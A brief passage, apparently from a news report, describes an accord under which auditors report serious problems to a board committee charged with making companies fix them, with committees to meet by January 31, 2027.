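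Under the accord, an auditor who finds a serious problem reports it to the board committee, which is responsible for making sure the company fixes it. The companies aim to have these committees meet by January 31, 2027.
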